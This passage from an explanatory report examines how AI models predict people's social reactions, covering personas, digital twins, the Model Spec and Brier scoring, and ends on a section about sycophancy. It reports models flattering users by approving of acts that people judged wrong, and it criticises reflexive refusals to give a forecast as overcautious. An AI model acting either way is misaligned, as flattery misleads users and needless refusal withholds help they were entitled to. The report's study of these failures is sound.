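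The models erred partly in how they connected feelings with actions. In the human answers, the chance of a sanction rose gradually as the observer's emotion grew stronger, but several models treated a sanction as almost certain once the emotion was moderate. Such a model could be right that a user's friend will feel hurt but wrong that she will confront the user. The models were also better at predicting what observers would do than what people thought observers should do.

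In predicting emotional reactions, Llama, GPT-OSS and GPT-5.2 tended to predict reactions that the raters didn't expect, while Claude tended to miss reactions that they did expect. This difference doesn't simply match the split between open models, whose weights anyone can download, and closed ones, which run only through their developers' services. Llama and GPT-OSS are open, but GPT-5.2 and Claude are both closed. When the observers were strangers, Llama identified 96% of the emotional reactions that raters expected, but 31% of the reactions it predicted were ones they didn't expect. For Claude, these figures were 73% and 20%.

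Errors like Llama's would make a user worry about people who don't care, while errors like Claude's might leave her unprepared for someone who does. These figures concern what strangers feel, so they don't show that Claude is equally restrained when predicting what strangers or friends will do.

The team suggests several reasons for the harshness but tested none of them. Training text may contain more outrage than everyday tolerance because people rarely write about the times they let something go. Later training may also reward decisive answers, and safety rules may push models towards condemning bad behaviour.

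The benchmark is also limited because it records how raters expected observers to react, and no observers' reactions were measured. As the previous section described, people tend to expect harsher judgement than they get. If these raters also overestimated punishment, the models are even further from reality than the comparison suggests. The raters may not have done so, since much of the earlier research was about people's fears for themselves, and these raters were predicting how someone else would be treated. But a whole community can share mistaken expectations of this kind. Psychologists use the term pluralistic ignorance when most members of a group misjudge what most of the group privately thinks, and harsh forecasts from an assistant could add to this misjudgement.

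*Direct and indirect punishment of norm violations in daily life* (Molho, Tybur and colleagues, 2020) followed 257 people and recorded their actual responses to 1,507 violations. People were more likely to confront an offender if they were the victim, had more power, or valued the offender more. They were more likely to gossip if the violation was severe, or if they had less power or cared less about the offender. In the wedding example, these findings suggest that the friend, who is the injured party and is fond of the user, would be more likely than a distant acquaintance to raise the matter directly. Colleagues who disapprove would be more likely to mention it to each other. An assistant could use these patterns to predict what form a reaction might take, but not how often people do nothing, which is where the models seem to go wrong.

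The American answers may not apply elsewhere either. *Perceptions of the appropriate response to norm violation in 57 societies* reports a survey of 22,863 people about how people should respond when someone breaks a norm. In countries where people considered physical confrontation and ostracism less appropriate, they considered gossip more appropriate. In such a country, an AI model could correctly predict that nobody will confront the user even if people gossip about her a good deal.

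### Good at one forecast and poor at another

These results suggest that it takes different skills to predict average approval, how approval varies between cultures, and what observers will do. The clearest sign is that, of the four models Eriksson and colleagues tested, Claude Opus 4.6 had the smallest average error within societies but was the worst at predicting which societies were stricter. A developer who reported only the average error would mislead readers about how well the model understands cultures.

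Even when a model predicts a judgement correctly, it may be wrong about the reasons for it. *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models* (2026) compares how people and models judge whistleblowers' moral character and motives, such as duty or self-interest. Models that agreed with people about character did not necessarily agree with them about motives. Suppose an assistant correctly predicts that the friend will be disappointed, but assumes she will blame the user's absence on ambition. It may advise the user to explain that they had no choice about the trip. If she is hurt because she thinks the user no longer cares about her, that explanation won't address her concern.

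An assistant has fairly good grounds for saying how Americans in general would rate an act, but much weaker grounds for saying how the user's relatives abroad would see it or whether anyone will bring it up. In the tests of average ratings, cultural differences and sanctions, the models also answered something like a survey question rather than a message from a worried user. A model that predicts harsh reactions on a questionnaire could still tell a user who is missing a wedding that everyone will understand.

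## Predicting one particular person, and what personas add

A user who asks "Will everyone think I'm selfish?" often cares most about one person's opinion, such as that of a mother, a manager or an ex. In the wedding example, that person is the friend getting married. Models' accuracy in predicting group averages doesn't extend to predicting what she will think.

### Why a good average can be a bad forecast

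Suppose two groups of a user's friends, ten in each, rate her decision from 1 (unforgivable) to 10 (perfectly fine). In her university group, six people give it a 6, two give it a 5 and two give it a 7. In her running club, six people give it an 8 and four give it a 3. Both averages are 6. If a rating below 5 counts as disapproval, nobody in the university group disapproves, but four of the ten runners do. An assistant that predicts a 6 for every friend is off by an average of 0.4 points in the university group and 2.4 points in the running club, where nobody gave a 6.

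People's opinions of the same person also vary. In *How Do Large Language Models Judge Social Attraction?*, Mahmud, Ullah and colleagues (2026) had 198 people and 14 models rate how appealing six invented employees seemed as friends. The models' average ratings correlated with the people's averages at about .98, but individual people agreed with one another much less. Only 53% to 56% of the variation in their ratings came from which employee they were rating. The rest came from differences between raters and from chance, which even a model that predicted every average exactly could not account for.

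The employees were also easy to tell apart, because the researchers wrote them to be attractive, mixed or unattractive company. The models exaggerated the contrast, scoring the attractive employees roughly half a point higher than people did on a seven-point scale, and the unattractive ones roughly half a point lower. The clearest disagreement was over Theo, whom the models rated lower than people did. Mahmud and colleagues tentatively suggest that this is because Theo shows limited warmth and isn't reliably available. If so, a model might also be too harsh about a friend who keeps cancelling for work.

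### Describing the person

People use persona prompts to move from predicting a group to predicting an individual. The user or developer writes a short description ("You are a 60-year-old mother of three who goes to church every week"), adds the situation, and asks the model to answer as that person would. The description gives the model only those few traits of the actual mother, and the model fills in the rest with whatever its training makes likely for someone who fits them.

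A persona panel asks the model to answer as each of several described people, then averages or counts the answers. To forecast the wedding guests' reaction, a developer might describe ten guests of different ages and backgrounds and ask the model to answer as each one.

Maiorano (2026), in *Do Synthetic Personas Predict Real Audience Response?*, tested a panel of ten demographic personas on old experiments by the website Upworthy, which had shown visitors different headlines for the same article and recorded how many clicked. Each persona scored every headline three times, and the same model also scored every headline thirty times as a generic reader. With Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, the panel's favourite was the real winner 39.1% of the time and the generic reader's favourite 54.8% of the time. With GPT-4.1, the figures were 42.0% and 61.7%.

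The study shows that adding ten plausible personas can make a forecast worse, but not that personas always do harm. It tested one panel of ten personas on 188 headline experiments, which were chosen because they had a clear winner. Maiorano doesn't establish why the panel did worse than the generic reader on headlines. In a less controlled comparison using Reddit posts, the panel picked winners more often than the generic reader did.

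Detailed personas also failed to help in *Distorted Perspectives of LLM-Simulated Preferences* (Kuric, Demcak and Krajcovic, 2026). The researchers gave GPT-4.1 the images from 29 real tests in which 2,073 people had chosen between designs such as app screens and notifications. When the model wrote answers for twenty participants at a time, its choices differed detectably from people's in 44% of the 78 tasks with a detailed description of the participants, and in 46% with no description.

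Simulating each participant from a separate persona raised that share to 91%. The simulated individuals varied far too little, and in a typical task nearly all picked the same option. Some people also said they disliked every option, but the models never produced that response. That would be a serious omission if a user asked whether her friend would prefer an early departure from the wedding or a long lunch the week after, and the friend resented both.

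The test wasn't an entirely fair measure of individual personas. Where a study hadn't targeted particular kinds of people, Kuric and colleagues filled in details such as age, education and personality from population statistics, so some personas didn't describe the actual participants. Preferences about screen designs may also be harder to predict from a personality sketch than reactions to a missed wedding. Still, a user who writes "my boss is 50 and very outgoing" gives the model little more information than these personas did.

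### Using the person's past answers

A digital twin adds evidence about the individual. A researcher puts a person's earlier answers in the prompt, asks the model how that person would answer a new question, and compares the prediction with the person's real answer.

*Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025), the largest of these tests, built twins from people's answers to more than 500 questions and tested them on 164 new outcomes. A perfect prediction scored 1, and an error of one point on a scale from 1 to 7 scored .833. The twins averaged .748. The same model averaged .746 with only 14 demographic facts about each person and .734 with no information about them, while random answers averaged .629. Newer models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, did not do better overall.

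The twins were somewhat better at telling people apart than at predicting their exact answers. Suppose two friends would rate the user's decision 2 and 4 out of 7. A model given only their ages and jobs might predict 3 for both. Their twins might predict 3 and 5, which correctly ranks the second friend as more forgiving, though both predictions are a point too high. Across people, the twins' answers correlated with the real ones at .20, compared with .15 for predictions based on demographics alone.

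Smaller records about a person have helped more when they were closer to the question. Han, Devkota and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized Prediction of Perceived Message Effectiveness Using Large Language Model-Based Digital Twins*, studied 301 young smokers who had each rated ten messages about quitting. A model that saw seven of a smoker's ratings predicted the other three better than a model that had up to 23 facts about the smoker but no past ratings. Furuhashi, Nakayama and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Can LLMs Simulate Real Learner Evaluations of Educational Feedback?*, found a similar benefit from giving a model six of a student's past evaluations. The students were Japanese high-school students evaluating feedback on their biology answers.

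Past behaviour can help as well. In *Grounding Language Models in Revealed Audience Behavior* (Jung and An, 2026), a model was much better at identifying which news article a reader had clicked when it was given the reader's earlier clicks.

The test closest to the wedding question is in *Towards Characterizing Subjectivity of Individuals through Modeling Value Conflicts and Trade-offs* (Lee and Goldwasser, 2025). It tests how well GPT-4o predicts whether each of the eight most active commenters on the Reddit forum r/AmITheAsshole would find a poster's behaviour acceptable. The score is macro F1, which runs from 0 to 100 and gives equal weight to "acceptable" and "unacceptable" verdicts.

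| Study | What the model predicted | Without the person's own record | With it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peng and colleagues | Survey answers | Correlation .15 | .20, from over 500 answers |
| Han and colleagues | Ratings of messages about quitting smoking | At most 39% exactly right | 45% to 49%, from seven ratings |
| Furuhashi and colleagues | Ratings of biology feedback | Correlation about .1 | Up to .48, from six evaluations |
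| Jung and An | Which article a reader clicked | 29% right (chance is 22%) | 38%, from earlier clicks |
| Lee and Goldwasser | Verdicts on everyday conflicts | F1 of 72, using strangers' comments | 75 to 78, using the person's own |

The studies differ too much to rank against one another, and the higher figures for Han's and Furuhashi's studies come from the best of several models or set-ups. But the results suggest that a few relevant examples help more than a large amount of general information. Lee and Goldwasser tested this within one study. GPT-4o scored 75.0 with random comments by the same person, 76.8 with five of the person's comments on similar situations, and 78.1 with comments selected for similar clashes of values.

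Some of the gain may come from learning how a person uses a rating scale. A smoker who rates most messages "very good" will probably do so again, whatever the next message says. Han and colleagues didn't compare their twins with simply guessing each smoker's usual rating. Furuhashi and colleagues calculated the correlation across all the students' ratings pooled together, so a model could raise it by learning which students rated generously. Knowing that a boss is generally easy-going is useful, but it doesn't settle how she would take a request for leave in the busiest week of the year.

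The Reddit result is limited in a different way, because the system used a kind of record that no user has of a friend. Each of the eight commenters had left at least 1,782 usable judgements, and the system could pick the most relevant ones. The commenters were also judging strangers.

### "My conservative father"

Users often describe the person whose judgment they're asking about with only a label. A user might write, "My conservative father will think I'm selfish for putting work first," and ask if she's right. The word "conservative" is some evidence of what he will think, but models tend to treat it as much stronger evidence than it is.

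Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *When Synthetic Users Fail*, gave four models the demographic details of real survey respondents and asked for each respondent's answers. They then calculated how much of the variation in those answers the respondents' group explained. Political leaning explained about 1.5% of the variation in real Americans' confidence in banks, but up to about 67% in the models' answers.

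Suppose two equally large political camps each have a bell-shaped spread of opinion about banks. If politics explains 1.5% of the variation, a random member of the more trusting camp trusts banks more than a random member of the other camp about 57% of the time, barely better than chance. If politics explains 67%, this happens about 98% of the time. A model that behaves as if the 67% figure were true would predict the father's view with near certainty, when its prediction should be close to a guess.

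The banks question is an extreme case, but models exaggerated the link for nearly every combination of question and group that Chen and colleagues examined, both in the American survey and in one covering 63 countries. The models' estimates of the gaps between groups were two to four times too large. More capable models stereotyped at least as strongly as the smallest one.

The models also did badly against a simple table that gives the most common answer among real people with the same demographics. On American attitudes, the best model only tied with the table. On values across countries, every model was 11 to 22 percentage points less accurate than the table. So when an assistant knows only that the father is conservative, its forecast is at best a summary of what such men usually say.

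Models exaggerate differences between groups and also understate differences within them. Peng and colleagues found that twins' answers varied less than people's on 154 of 164 outcomes. Even when the prompt included hundreds of a person's own answers, the twin's replies were closer to those of a model given only the person's demographics than to the person's own. So a user who describes her conservative father at length may still get a typical conservative father's reaction, worded as if it were her own father's.

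A user can try to correct the label by writing that her father is conservative but relaxed about weddings, but that may not be enough. *Veracity labels flip the emotional tone of language models* (2026) describes work by Liu and colleagues in which models sometimes took a position stereotypical of the persona's group instead of the one they were supposed to take. Political instructions in a persona can add to the problem. *From Caricature to Collective Artifact* (2026) reports that they drove simulated social networks towards polarisation more than demographic labels alone did.

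A persona's age can also shift a model's moral judgement. In *Synthetic Socratic Debates* (2025), models that answered as 60-year-olds tended to put more blame on the person telling the story. Earlier research cited in the paper found that older adults judge harmful outcomes more severely, so the shift may be partly accurate for older people as a group. The user's father may still be an exception. If he once missed his own brother's wedding because of a harvest, that is better evidence of how he will see a work trip than his age and politics are. The assistant can ask whether anything like that has happened.

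### "Answer as my boss would"

Suppose the user also needs her manager to approve a shorter trip, so that she can at least attend the wedding dinner. She asks the assistant to answer as her manager would. If she says nothing more about her manager, the assistant will play a generic one. The reply may be vivid and convincingly phrased, but the assistant can write that way without knowing anything about her manager.

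A role-played person may also be too easy to win over. Chen (2026), in *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away*, used 2,790 real conversations between an AI sales agent and customers of a Chinese matchmaking service. At several points in a conversation, a model given the customer's profile and the conversation so far wrote the customer's next message. Real customers who never bought anything resisted in 25.1% of these messages, while their simulated versions resisted in 13.5%. The simulated customers spent more time weighing up the offer, whereas real ones said they were busy and stopped replying.

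Chen then told the model that customers might be bored, impatient or uninterested. This reduced the average error, but the model now made eventual buyers too reluctant and still failed to identify the people who would walk away. A user who rehearses her request with a simulated boss could likewise come to expect a negotiation when the real boss would just say no. On questionnaires, models have tended to over-predict punishment, so the direction of their errors may depend on whether the user asks them to predict someone's reaction or to play that person.

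A simulated person's stated choices are also a weak guide to what real people do. Jung and An asked a small model, Qwen3-8B, which of two Upworthy headlines it would click as a reader. It picked the more successful one 53.7% of the time, and it favoured headlines with question marks, which real readers clicked less. After they trained the model on actual clicks, it was right 86.5% of the time. Claude Opus 5.5, a much stronger model without that training, scored 72.1%.

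A user can't train a model on her boss's behaviour, but she can describe some of it. The most useful detail is probably how the boss reacted the last time someone asked for something similar. A case where the boss reacted differently may also help, because it can show what changes the boss's mind. When Lee and Goldwasser made sure the examples included opposite verdicts, the score rose slightly, from 76.8 to 77.4.

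The boss's own words are more useful for predicting her judgment than a list of her decisions. When GPT-4o was given only the titles of five similar situations and the commenter's verdicts, it scored 72.9, hardly better than with strangers' comments. It scored 76.8 when it was given what the commenter had written. The text presumably helps because it contains reasons. If the boss wrote "No, because the client is flying in on Friday", you could infer that a different Friday might be fine, which you couldn't infer from "no" alone.

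An assistant probably gains less from such examples than the models in these studies did. The smokers had rated messages chosen at random, but a user chooses which of her boss's reactions to report, and if she expects a bad reaction, she will tend to recall bad ones. An assistant can partly correct for this by asking about her last few requests, however her boss responded, instead of the ones that stand out.

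### The person who isn't there

The details that improve a forecast are about someone who isn't part of the conversation. The students in Furuhashi's study consented, themselves or through their guardians, and the Reddit commenters posted their verdicts in public. The boss has done neither, and she doesn't know that her messages are now in a chatbot's history.

Researchers call this interdependent privacy, because one person's privacy depends on what other people disclose. *IDP-Bench* (2026) benchmarks how well models protect personal information in such situations.

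Some users are careful about what they tell an AI about other people. *Chatting with Confidants or Corporations?* (2026) reports interviews with people who use AI companions, some of whom felt safer confiding in the AI than in the people around them. One had told the AI what was going on in the lives of family and friends. Another avoided saying anything about other people that would upset them if said to their face.

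Asking a chatbot whether the boss is likely to be angry may in one way protect the boss's privacy better than asking a colleague, who might tell others at work. But a chat service may keep a verbatim copy of any messages from the boss that the user shares, which a colleague probably wouldn't. The risk grows if the assistant remembers details between conversations, because a few complaints about a manager can build up into a record of her moods, health and marriage.

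A useful forecast doesn't seem to require a full record of the person. Peng and colleagues replaced each person's record of about 128,000 characters with a summary a tenth as long, and the twins did about as well. The user could write, "She agreed when a colleague gave a month's notice for a family event, and she was annoyed when someone cancelled the day before." That gives the assistant two contrasting reactions and a likely reason for the difference, without names or private circumstances. If the boss's exact words matter, the user can quote only the sentence about the trip. An assistant can help by asking only for details that could change its forecast, rather than for the whole email thread.

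The forecast can also affect the person being predicted. If the assistant wrongly concludes from two bad days that the boss holds grudges, the user may become guarded around her or stop asking for things, and the boss will have no chance to correct the mistake.

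## Whether to give a forecast, and how to state its uncertainty

Since models predict individuals so poorly, an assistant could decline to try. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the public document that sets out how the company wants its models to behave, gives the example of a user who writes that he has cheated on his girlfriend and asks whether she will ever forgive him. In the reply that OpenAI approves, the assistant offers sympathy and then says, "Forgiveness is deeply personal, so I can't predict how she'll respond." It then offers general insights into rebuilding trust and asks whether he wants to talk about his feelings or hopes. The reply that OpenAI rejects begins, "I'm sure she'll forgive you if you're truly sorry."

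OpenAI objects to a falsely reassuring forecast because the model has decided to lie to make the user less anxious. The company lets its models answer pleasantries such as "how are you?" naturally, but it forbids white lies. The ban is part of a general rule against lying that only an explicit instruction from a user or developer can lift, so a user who is obviously desperate for good news hasn't given the model permission to invent some.

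The rejected reply has another fault, which OpenAI doesn't mention. Its promise of forgiveness applies only "if you're truly sorry", so it can never turn out wrong. If the girlfriend leaves, the user can conclude only that he wasn't sorry enough.

Both replies come from the October 27, 2025 version. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the August 18, 2026 revision clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises and added a section about being clear on capabilities and limits. The notes don't mention the forgiveness example or white lies, which suggests that both remain. This isn't certain, because the notes also refer to a few small changes without listing them.

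On October 29, 2026, OpenAI replaced the August version of its Model Spec with one organised around five values (*An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). One of them is honesty and transparency, which includes being truthful about the model's uncertainty, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). The model should also not tell people what it thinks they want to hear, according to Constantin's *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (2026). A confident promise of forgiveness would break both rules, whether or not the new version keeps the example.

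*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, by the commentator Mowshowitz (2026), compared the October text with the previous one and judged them similar in philosophy and practice. Its main new criticism was that many of the added examples have answers too obvious to teach a model what to do in hard cases. The forgiveness example is older but has the same weakness. Almost anyone would reject a reply that promises forgiveness based on one sentence about the couple. The harder choice is between declining to forecast and giving an honest forecast with its uncertainty stated, and the example doesn't include such a forecast.

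### The case for declining

The approved reply gives only one reason for declining, that forgiveness is personal. A fuller argument might go like this:

1. People differ so much that what most of them would do says little about what this person will do.
2. The assistant has heard only the user's side.
3. Users will trust a forecast more than it deserves, especially if it contains a number.
4. So the assistant should not give a forecast, and should offer general help instead.

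People differ a great deal, so the forecast should be uncertain, but it can still be informative. If the base rate of forgiveness were 40%, a user who thought he had no chance of being forgiven, or was sure he would be, would learn something from hearing it.

It is hard to find a base rate for cases similar to the user's. "People whose partner cheated" includes people whose partner confessed the next morning and people who discovered a two-year affair. "Forgive" could mean staying in the relationship, or no longer being angry ten years after it ended. For a user who will miss her friend's wedding, the closest experiments involved declined invitations to museums and the cinema. An assistant can still use such evidence, but it should allow for a wider range of outcomes than the studies found.

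The worry about one-sided accounts is also justified, but it applies to general help too. If the girlfriend has told the user to stop contacting her and he hasn't mentioned it, the approved reply's communication strategies could do more harm than a cautious forecast would. An assistant can reduce the problem by asking for the missing facts or by saying what its forecast assumes. The approved reply doesn't ask anything like "Did you tell her, or did she find out?", which would be useful here. Some facts will stay hidden because the user doesn't think to mention them and the assistant doesn't think to ask, so an assistant that has heard only one side should rarely be nearly certain of anything.

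"There is a 63% chance that she'll forgive you" conveys false confidence because it sounds like the result of a measurement. The assistant can avoid this by saying "more likely than not" instead of declining to give a forecast. If it declines, the wedding user will probably keep the forecast she already has, which is that everyone will think she is selfish. The assistant's forecast doesn't need to be very good to be better than hers.

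OpenAI's cheating example gives the model so little information that a near-refusal is close to the honest answer. The assistant could still say more: "I don't know. Some people forgive this and some never do, and a lot may depend on how she found out and whether it's over." If the user then said that he had confessed and that she had forgiven something similar before, the assistant would have grounds for a guess, and "I can't predict" would no longer be quite true.

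### How this fits with OpenAI's other rules

OpenAI counts it as lying by omission if a model deliberately withholds information that would materially change the user's understanding of the truth. An assistant comes close to this if it has good reason to think most of the wedding guests won't care, but tells the user only that it can't predict their reactions. A model that has no estimate isn't withholding one, so whether this criticism is fair depends on what the model could have worked out.

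The same document's guideline on expressing uncertainty lists several sources of uncertainty, including predictions of the future and facts that are private or subjective. Whether the girlfriend will forgive the user involves all of these. In such cases, OpenAI asks the model to express uncertainty or qualify its answer, and to do so more explicitly when a mistake would have worse consequences for the user. Under another guideline, a model that lacks information should usually attempt an answer and tell the user what further details would help, unless the task is too unclear or a wrong assumption would do too much harm.

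A qualified forecast fits those guidelines better than a refusal does. The forgiveness example doesn't outright contradict them, because OpenAI uses it to illustrate the ban on white lies and doesn't claim that declining is the only acceptable reply. But a developer or a model could easily learn the wrong lesson from it, that questions about other people's feelings have no answer.

The October 2026 version also supports forecasting. In Newsroom America's summary, the model should strengthen people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. According to a passage Mowshowitz quotes, it should point out consequences a user may have overlooked, such as that they might regret sending an angry email, but leave the decision to them. A friend's hurt feelings at a missed wedding are one such consequence. If the user hasn't yet booked the flight, a forecast lets her consider them before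 deciding for herself.

It is unclear how well OpenAI's models follow these particular rules. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) tested them on 596 short prompts covering 225 clauses of the Model Spec, with GPT-5 Thinking grading the replies. GPT-4o complied 72% of the time, GPT-5 Thinking 89% and GPT-5.4 Thinking 87%. The test had fewer than three prompts per clause on average, so we can't tell from these totals how a model handles white lies about forgiveness. Guo and Wolfe also warn against taking the absolute scores too seriously, because they didn't weight the prompts by importance or by how often such requests occur in real use.

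### Scoring a forecast

To say that one forecast is better than another, we need a way to score them. Let p be the probability that the assistant states, and let o be the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. An assistant is perfectly calibrated if, for every value of p, the event happens in a proportion p of the cases where it gave that forecast:

P(o = 1 | forecast = p) = p

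The Brier score, named after the meteorologist Glenn Brier, is the mean of (p − o)² over all forecasts. A perfect score is 0, and the worst is 1, which a forecaster gets by being certain and wrong every time.

Suppose twelve guests notice that the user is missing from the wedding, and three of them think less of her for it. The assistant knows nothing about the individual guests, so it gives each the same probability of thinking less of her. If that probability is 0.2, the forecast is off by 0.8 for the three who do and by 0.2 for the other nine. Its score, the mean squared error, is (3 × 0.64 + 9 × 0.04) / 12 = 0.19.

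| Probability given for each guest | Roughly what the assistant tells the user | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | "Nobody will think less of you" | 0.25 |
| 0.2 | "A few might, but most won't" | 0.19 |
| 0.5 | "It could go either way" | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | "Nearly everyone will" | 0.61 |

The user's own fear, in the last row, scores far worse than the rest. Flat reassurance is right about the nine of twelve guests who don't mind, but it scores only as well as treating every guest as a coin toss, because the Brier score penalises large errors heavily and the reassuring forecast is as wrong as it could be about the other three.

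A little algebra explains the pattern. If a proportion b of the guests think less of the user, and the assistant gives the same probability p for all of them, its score is b(1 − p)² + (1 − b)p², which simplifies to

(p − b)² + b(1 − b)

The first part is the penalty for poor calibration, which is zero when p equals b. With three guests out of twelve, b is 0.25, and the second part is about 0.19 whatever forecast the assistant gives. A forecast of 0.2 therefore scores almost as well as the best single forecast for the whole group.

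The assistant can do better only by distinguishing between guests. Suppose it gives a probability of 0.6 for the three closest to the bride and 0.1 for the other nine. Two of the three turn out to think less of the user, and so does one of the nine. The score falls to 0.13, although the assistant was badly wrong about one distant guest. This forecast also helps the user decide whom to speak to before the wedding, which a forecast of 0.25 for everyone wouldn't do, even though it would be perfectly calibrated here.

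A forecaster scored by the same formula has no reason to misstate what it believes. If the assistant believes the chance of disapproval is q but states p, its expected score is (p − q)² + q(1 − q), which is lowest, and therefore best, when p equals q. Understating the chance to be kind raises the expected score as much as overstating it by the same amount.

OpenAI ranks responses to a question from a confident right answer down to a confident wrong one, and puts not answering in the middle. The Brier score gives the same order if we treat a hedged answer as 70% confidence and not answering as 50%.

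| Result | Forecast | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Confident right answer | 100%, and it happens | 0 |
| Hedged right answer | 70%, and it happens | 0.09 |
| No answer | Counted as 50% | 0.25 |
| Hedged wrong answer | 70%, and it doesn't happen | 0.49 |
| Confident wrong answer | 100%, and it doesn't happen | 1 |

Although a confident right answer ranks highest, a developer who trains an assistant for confidence can worsen its average score. Rounding 70% up to certainty improves the score by only 0.09 when the assistant is right and worsens it by 0.51 when it is wrong. Rounding up improves the average score only if the assistant's 70% forecasts are right more than 85% of the time, which would mean that 70% was too low.

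Counting no answer as 50% scores refusals too favorably, because it assumes that the user has no opinion of her own. If she still believes that each guest has a 90% chance of thinking less of her, her score after a refusal is 0.61.

An assistant could be right that any given guest probably won't mind, and still be wrong to conclude that nobody will. If each of twelve guests has a 20% chance of thinking less of the user, and their opinions are independent, the chance that none of them does is 0.8^12, or about 7%. The guests' opinions aren't actually independent, since they talk to each other and will take their cue from the bride. This makes it more likely both that nobody minds and that many of them do.

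### What "probably" tells the user

A stated probability is useful only if the assistant's confidence reflects how likely it is to be right, and there are reasons to doubt that it does on social questions. Dillion and colleagues found that models were poor at identifying which of their own estimates were likely to be wrong, and Chen and colleagues found that models gave too much weight to labels such as "conservative". These findings are grounds for keeping forecasts moderate. They don't show how far off an assistant's "70%" would be in the wedding case, because neither study had a model tell a user how likely a friend was to be hurt and then checked with the friend.

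By default, OpenAI wants its models to express uncertainty in conversational language and to avoid percentages unless the user or developer asks for them. Its sample phrases for an answer that may well be wrong include "I think", "I believe" and "It might be". These phrases show that the assistant has doubts, but not how likely the event is. "She might be upset" is true whether the chance is 5% or 95%, so the user learns little from it and nobody could show it was wrong.

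"Probably" means more than an even chance, but one user may take it to mean 55% and another 90%. Suppose a perfectly calibrated assistant says "probably" whenever it thinks the chance is 60%. Over many such cases, its forecasts would have a Brier score of 0.24, where lower is better. A user who always hears 90% would be misinformed even though the assistant's estimates were right, and their expectations would score 0.33, which is worse than the 0.25 they would get by always forecasting 50%.

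An assistant can make its estimate clearer without claiming much precision. "More likely than not, but I wouldn't be surprised if she took it well" shows that the assistant doesn't mean 90%. "If ten friends were in her position, I'd guess six of them would be hurt" is nearly a percentage, but it sounds like the rough guess it is. If the user asks for a number, OpenAI's guideline allows the assistant to give one, and the assistant can add that the number is a judgement and isn't based on any study of missed weddings.

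Saying that a friend will "probably be hurt" conveys how likely the reaction is but not how strong it will be. The user may think the friendship will be ruined when the assistant only means that the friend will be disappointed for an afternoon. A range of severity helps, for example "anything from a pang on the day to a few weeks of feeling let down".

When an unlikely outcome could cause serious harm, an assistant should discuss it first. Suppose a user asks how her husband will take the news that she is leaving him, and she mentions that he once broke down a door. "He'll probably accept it" could be true, but it would be a bad answer because she has to plan for the chance that he won't. OpenAI asks for heightened caution where a mistake could lead to serious harm. Here, that means discussing the danger and how she could tell him safely before discussing his most likely reaction. If a user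 asks how a friend will react to a missed wedding, the assistant can start with the most likely reaction, because the worst realistic outcome is a damaged friendship.

### A reply to the wedding question

Suppose the user has told the assistant that she gave plenty of notice, that she couldn't move the trip, and that she and the bride have been friends for ten years. The assistant could answer:

> I doubt everyone will. Most of the guests probably won't give it much thought, though one or two people close to her might hold it against you. I think your friend will be hurt, which could mean a pang on the day or feeling let down for a few weeks, but I'd be surprised if it ended a ten-year friendship. I've never met her, though, and I only know what you've told me. I'd expect her to take it harder if you had promised to make a speech, and better if she has already told you to go. How has she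 reacted when other people missed things that mattered to her? From what you've said, I don't think you're being selfish, though she could agree with that and still be hurt.

The reply splits "everyone" into the guests and the friend because the evidence about them differs. People who miss an event tend to overestimate how much the group notices, so the forecast for the guests can be fairly reassuring. The forecast for the friend is less certain and less comforting. The studies of declined invitations give some reason to think the friendship will survive, but not enough to promise it, so the assistant says only that it would be surprised if the friendship ended.

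From the details about the speech and the friend's earlier reaction, the user can see what the forecast depends on. If she did promise a speech, she now knows that the forecast was too optimistic, even if she never writes back. The assistant ends by asking how the person has reacted before, because this kind of evidence improved predictions about individuals in earlier studies.

The assistant gives its verdict last and separately, so the user is less likely to mistake "I don't think so" for a prediction about her friend. It could leave the verdict out if she had asked only how people would react. But she used the word "selfish", so she may well want to know what the assistant thinks, and she might take silence as a yes.

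A refusal modelled on OpenAI's example would read something like "Everyone reacts differently, so I can't predict what people will think. How are you feeling about it?" Its only false claim may be that the assistant can't predict what people will think. But it treats the groom's cousin and the bride as equally hard to predict, and it gives the user no reason to revise her belief that they will all condemn her.

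An assistant might hedge by saying, "Some people might be disappointed, but the ones who care about you will understand." The first half is vague enough to fit almost any outcome. The second half could do harm, because it implies that if the friend is hurt, she doesn't care about the user. The friend is probably the guest who cares most, and she is also the most likely to be hurt.

The full reply is three paragraphs long, and a user who is typing in an airport queue, already in tears, may not take it all in. The assistant could begin with "Most of them won't. Your friend will probably be hurt, but I doubt it will end the friendship", and add the rest if she wants to talk about it. This shorter reply still gives separate predictions for the guests and the friend. But it leaves out what would change the forecast, so if the user then mentions that she was supposed to make a speech, the assistant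 should tell her that it now expects the friend to take it harder.

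## Why assistants tend to side with the user

Assistants often approve of what a user has done when other people wouldn't. If a user asks whether everyone will think she's selfish for missing a wedding, the assistant may therefore judge her too kindly, and she could easily mistake its opinion for a prediction of what others will think.

### How models' verdicts compare with people's

The largest comparison is in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, published in *Science* in March 2026. The researchers tested 11 models, including GPT-4o and versions of Claude, Gemini and Llama, on 11,587 requests and statements. Some replies explicitly approved of what the user had done or planned to do, some explicitly didn't, and many did neither. They left out the last group and calculated what share of the rest approved.

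| What the models were given | Number | People approved | Models approved, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| General requests for advice | 3,027 | 39% | about 87% |
| Forum posts whose authors were voted in the wrong | 2,000 | 0% | 51% |
| Statements describing harmful acts | 6,560 | no figure | 47% |

The 87% is an inference. According to the article, models approved "48% more" than people did on the general requests, which could mean 48 percentage points more or about 1.5 times the human rate. Stanford's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice* gives a combined figure of 49% for the general requests and the forum posts. Both figures seem to be percentage points, because people approved of none of the forum posts and a percentage increase can't be calculated from zero.

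On the general requests, the typical model took a clear position in only about 885 of its 3,027 replies. The high approval rate applies to those replies and excludes the larger number in which the model just offered suggestions.

The forum posts come from r/AmITheAsshole. One poster had left rubbish in a park without bins. According to The Decoder, GPT-4o replied that the intention to clean up was commendable and the lack of bins unfortunate. Another user had deceived a girlfriend for two years by pretending to be unemployed. According to Stanford, a model called this "unconventional" but said it seemed to come from a genuine desire to understand the relationship. The models rarely said outright that users were right. They more often used neutral, academic language like this, which may make the approval harder to notice.

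### Are forum votes a fair standard?
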